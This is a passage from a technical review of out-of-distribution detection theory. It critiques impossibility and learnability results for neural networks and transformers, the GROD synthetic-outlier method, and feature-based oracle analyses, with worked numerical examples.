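The theorem applies to these images, but its guarantee comes from the earlier learner that accepts only the inputs it has seen. With k possible inputs and n examples, that learner's risk bound is k/(en), which stays above 1 until n exceeds 10^7397. The learner would flag almost every new photograph, since two photographs rarely match in every pixel. Other learners also do badly in the worst case, because the no-free-lunch argument shows that any learner with at most k/3 examples has an average α-risk of at least 0.25 in some domain at α = 1/2.

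Learning OOD detection in the separate space would also require an impossibly large network. With one ID class and finitely many inputs, the hypothesis class must contain almost every possible detector. For k possible inputs there are 2^k detectors, so specifying one takes about k bits, which is 10^7398 bits here. A network with a trillion 16-bit weights has only 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it lacks nearly all of these detectors. OOD detection is therefore not learnable in the separate space with this network or any other we could build.

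This failure matters little in practice because it relies on domains where, for example, the ID images are a random half of all possible pixel patterns. The theorem is therefore little evidence for or against real detectors.

Fang and colleagues nevertheless regard this result as theoretical support for the MSP, temperature scaling and the energy score. That reading is generous, because the proof requires only a network that can push the score above or below the threshold at any chosen input, and the first logit alone would work just as well as a score. The proof also doesn't show that ordinary training on ID classes finds the right weights.

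### Density-based spaces and overlap

A network of realistic size may be enough in a density-based space, where the equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs has a density between 1/b and b. Fang and colleagues prove that, with a single ID class and a reference measure of finite total size, four conditions are equivalent for both classes of networks: OOD detection is learnable, the linear condition holds, the compatibility condition holds, and the class contains a perfect detector for every domain. They assume that in each domain some detector reaches the lowest risk, rather than detectors only getting arbitrarily close to it.

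The equivalence follows from what the networks can represent.

1. If OOD detection is learnable, the linear condition holds, as it does in every priori-unknown space.
2. The class contains a detector that accepts everything and one that flags everything, so the lowest ID risk and the lowest OOD risk are both zero. By the linear condition, the lowest α-risk is then zero too, and some detector attains it.
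3. If every domain has a perfect detector, the density bounds and the finite VC dimension make OOD detection learnable.

Compatibility fits into the same chain, because it follows from having perfect detectors and implies the linear condition.

For example, divide [0, 1] into 14 equal cells, and let ID and OOD inputs be uniform on alternate cells. The mixture has density 1 everywhere, so this domain meets the density condition for every b ≥ 1. A perfect detector has to switch between ID and OOD 13 times, but the network with ten hidden units can switch only 11. If the domain space contains this domain, OOD detection isn't learnable with that network. A wider network can switch often enough for 14 cells, but if the space allows any number of cells, every fixed network fails.

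Overlap between ID and OOD inputs is a problem for networks of every size. With one ID class, these networks can reduce either the ID risk or the OOD risk to zero when each is considered separately. By the earlier result, OOD detection is therefore unlearnable in any priori-unknown space that contains even one domain with overlap.

Fang and colleagues prove the same finiteness theorem under AUC. For density-based spaces, they show that perfect scores are sufficient for learnability, but they do not show that perfect scores are necessary.

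### The extension to transformers

A transformer divides its input into parts, such as words or patches of an image. Its attention layers combine information from different parts, and small fully connected networks between these layers process each part separately. *How Out-of-Distribution Detection Learning Theory Enhances Transformer* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2026) proves the same theorem for transformers that classify and detect. Under the same condition on the loss, OOD detection is learnable in the separate space if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. The proof follows Fang and colleagues' and uses known results about which functions transformers can approximate.

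The theory gives two architectures that should be large enough. One has narrow layers, and its depth grows in proportion to (1/δ)^d, where d is the number of values in an input and δ is the spacing of a grid that can tell the possible inputs apart. For the small colour images, a spacing of 1/256 gives at least 10^7398 layers.

The other has only two layers, and its width depends on d and the number of classes but not on the number of possible inputs. That width can't be enough in general. If the input is a single number and there is one ID class, the formula gives a width of 12. The difference between the two outputs then has at most 13³ = 2,197 straight pieces, so the detector can switch at most 2,197 times. If the possible inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10,000, it can't accept the odd numbers and flag the even ones. The main theorem still holds, but the width has to grow with the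 number of possible inputs.

### A "probability of learnability"

Zhou and colleagues also want to measure how close a smaller transformer comes to making OOD detection learnable. They define a "probability of learnability" as the largest share of the data, measured by volume, on which detection is learnable. But their theorems about it assume finitely many possible inputs, and a finite set of points has zero volume, so the share is 0/0.

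Their proof bounds something closer to the chance that a two-layer transformer can reproduce every possible labelling of the inputs. With n possible inputs and K + 1 labels, there are (K + 1)^n labellings. For each one, K + 1 outputs have to be accurate, and each output is accurate with probability at least 1 − η. Multiplying these probabilities gives

probability of learnability ≥ (1 − η)^((K+1)^(n+1)).

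The error η approaches zero as the attention layers widen and the fully connected layers grow even faster. For detectors that use a score, the exponent is larger by one.

The exponent makes the bound very weak even for tiny problems. With K = 1 and n = 10 possible inputs, the exponent is 2^11 = 2,048. If 1 − η is 0.999, the bound is 0.999^2048, or about 0.13. With 20 possible inputs and the same η, the bound falls to about 10^(−911), and η would have to be about 5 × 10^(−8) to raise it to 0.9.

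Multiplying the probabilities also requires the events to be independent, which Zhou and colleagues assume. Without independence, we can only subtract the sum of the failure probabilities from 1, and 1 − 2,048 × 0.001 is negative. Detection may still work when the bound is low, and Zhou and colleagues point out that their bound isn't the best possible.

In the theorem, n is the number of possible inputs, so collecting more training examples doesn't change it. The paper describes n as the amount of data and concludes that models must grow as the data become more complex. But storing the same photographs with 16 bits per channel instead of 8 would increase n enormously, while the detection task would hardly change.

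### Training with synthetic outliers

Zhou and colleagues attribute part of the gap between theory and practice to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for naming the right ID class and doesn't separately penalise confusing ID with OOD. They therefore add a term that merges the K class probabilities into one and compares it with the probability of OOD:

loss = (1 − γ) × classification loss + γ × ID–OOD loss.

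The parameter γ, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms. With only ID examples, a network can make the new term small by giving OOD a probability near zero for every input, so it would accept them all.

Their method, GROD, therefore creates artificial outliers from the network's internal features. It finds ID features at the edge of the whole dataset and of individual classes, then places clusters of outliers slightly farther out. It discards outliers that look too much like ID features and trains the network on the rest together with the real data. In a test on synthetic data, three clusters of outliers worked better than one or none.

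The experiments compared GROD with other detectors at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, GROD accepted 3.0% of OOD images on average over six datasets, compared with 5.4% for the best competitor and 11.0% for the MSP. It accepted almost no images of textures but 14.5% of CIFAR-100 images. The detectors did much worse on text. With a language model, IMDB film reviews as ID data and Yelp reviews as OOD data, GROD accepted 83% of the OOD reviews and the best competitor accepted 94%.

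GROD computes these outliers from the ID sample, so they provide no information about the real OOD distribution, and the impossibility theorems still apply to the whole procedure. Using the outliers means assuming that OOD inputs have features just outside the ID features, which is much like choosing a reference measure µ. The results suggest that this assumption suits some pairs of datasets much better than others.

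### What a network's features can separate

To find out how much error comes from the features, Li and colleagues trained detectors using labelled OOD images, which a real learner wouldn't have. They took four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and three sets of OOD images: ImageNet-OOD (other ImageNet categories), Textures, and iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals). For each pairing of network and OOD set, they trained a linear classifier on labelled ID and OOD features and measured its AUC on new images.

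They treat the remaining error of this "oracle", 1 minus its AUC, as irreducible for every method that uses the same features. This error was substantial on the harder OOD sets. In a later test with larger models, it was still over 5% against ImageNet-OOD for a very large transformer pretrained on internet-scale data.

The oracle's error estimates the lowest error that the hypothesis class, linear scores on these features, can achieve when the learner has examples from both distributions. It is only an estimate because a classifier trained on a finite sample may not find the best linear score.

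Nonlinear detectors can do better than linear ones. Suppose a network's only feature is uniform on [−1, 1] for ID inputs, while for OOD inputs it falls in [−3, −2] half the time and in [2, 3] the other half. Every linear score has an AUC of 0.5, but the distance from 0 separates ID from OOD inputs perfectly. Many practical detectors are nonlinear because they use distances, so "irreducible" is too strong. The limit for all detectors that use the features depends on how much the ID and OOD feature distributions overlap, and a detector that uses the original image may do better still.

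Li and colleagues also measured how much worse detection is when the relevant features are unknown. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from the class averages and adjusts for how much ID features vary in each direction. They restricted it to the 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions in which the ID and OOD features together varied most, keeping whichever number gave the highest AUC. This raised the AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

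The best directions depended on the OOD set. The 32 directions that helped one transformer detect ImageNet-OOD made it worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. So the features contained useful information, but the learner couldn't find it without knowing which OOD inputs to expect. A domain space is meant to supply that knowledge.

The features seem to be the problem in the dog example from the first section, where the Mahalanobis distance had an AUC of only 0.537. The network classified its three training classes with 95% accuracy, but when Li and colleagues plotted the features along their two directions of greatest variation, dogs and cats overlapped almost completely. The plot doesn't rule out some other way to separate dogs from cats using these features, since Li and colleagues didn't report an oracle for this network.

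Training on images that are all alike in some respect can also leave a network without features useful for detection. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained on a single kind of image, such as tissue samples or satellite photographs. Features shared by all the training images don't help tell the classes apart, so training tends to suppress them. In their tests, some of these networks accepted more than half the images from different domains.

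Yang and colleagues improved detection by also training each network to imitate features from DINOv2, a model pretrained on many kinds of images. At the usual 95% threshold, this lowered the share of OOD images accepted by a nearest-neighbour detector by an average of 12.9 percentage points. DINOv2's own features worked well against other domains, where the detector accepted 1.1% of OOD images, but failed on new classes within the same domain, where it accepted 81%. The added training changed the hypothesis class by using information from outside the ID sample, and how much this helps depends on the type of OOD input.

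### Why detectors do well on some benchmarks

Li and colleagues argue that an out-of-distribution detector should decide whether an input came from another distribution, but detectors based on classifiers instead test whether it has unusual features or an uncertain class.

A network's uncertainty about an image's class can be a poor guide to whether the image is OOD. A photograph that shows several objects may have an uncertain class even though it comes from the ID distribution. Li and colleagues found that uncertainty scores distinguished such ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUC of only about 0.6. A network can also be confident about an OOD image. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks. Across 14 larger networks and three OOD datasets, the MSP accepted an average of 66.5% of OOD images at the usual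 threshold.

Garov and Chaudhuri observe that detectors work reasonably well on many benchmarks, although the theory is pessimistic. They think it plausible that real data and benchmarks have "certain good properties", and that detectors face average cases rather than the worst ones. In that case, class uncertainty could be a useful signal even though the goal is to know whether an input is out-of-distribution.

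The two views are compatible, because a score that measures the wrong thing can still separate ID from OOD inputs if they happen to differ in what it measures. Li and colleagues show that we can't rely on this. Their criticism also applies to detectors other than classifiers, since any detector trained only on ID data needs an assumption about where OOD inputs lie.

They recommend methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. One of their examples shows why this isn't enough. ID inputs again come from N(0, 1) and OOD inputs from N(2, 1), and the score is the density of a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1. The correct model of the ID data, with m = 0, ranks inputs in the same order as −|x| and has an AUC of 0.86. Moving m far below zero gives a much worse model of the ID data but raises the AUC to 0.92, because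 the score then ranks inputs almost as −x does. We can't tell from the ID data which way to move m.

Benchmark results also suggest that any favourable structure is specific to particular networks and datasets. ODIN accepted only 4.3% of OOD images in the test described earlier. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, which used a transformer and other OOD datasets with CIFAR-10, it accepted 65% on average, far more than the plain MSP did.

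There may still be regularities we can use. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best detectors vary with the geometry of a network's features, such as how tightly each class clusters. They used eight measurements of this geometry on ID training data to predict a shortlist of detectors for a new type of network. The gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best one overall was 55–80% smaller than the gap for the strongest single detector applied everywhere.

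This partly supports Garov and Chaudhuri's view, because the worst-case theory gives no reason to expect such a pattern. However, the comparison favours the shortlist, since a user without OOD data wouldn't know which shortlisted detector is best. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also fitted their predictor to the results of other networks on OOD datasets. The method needs no OOD data for the new network, but it assumes that future OOD inputs will resemble those in the benchmarks.
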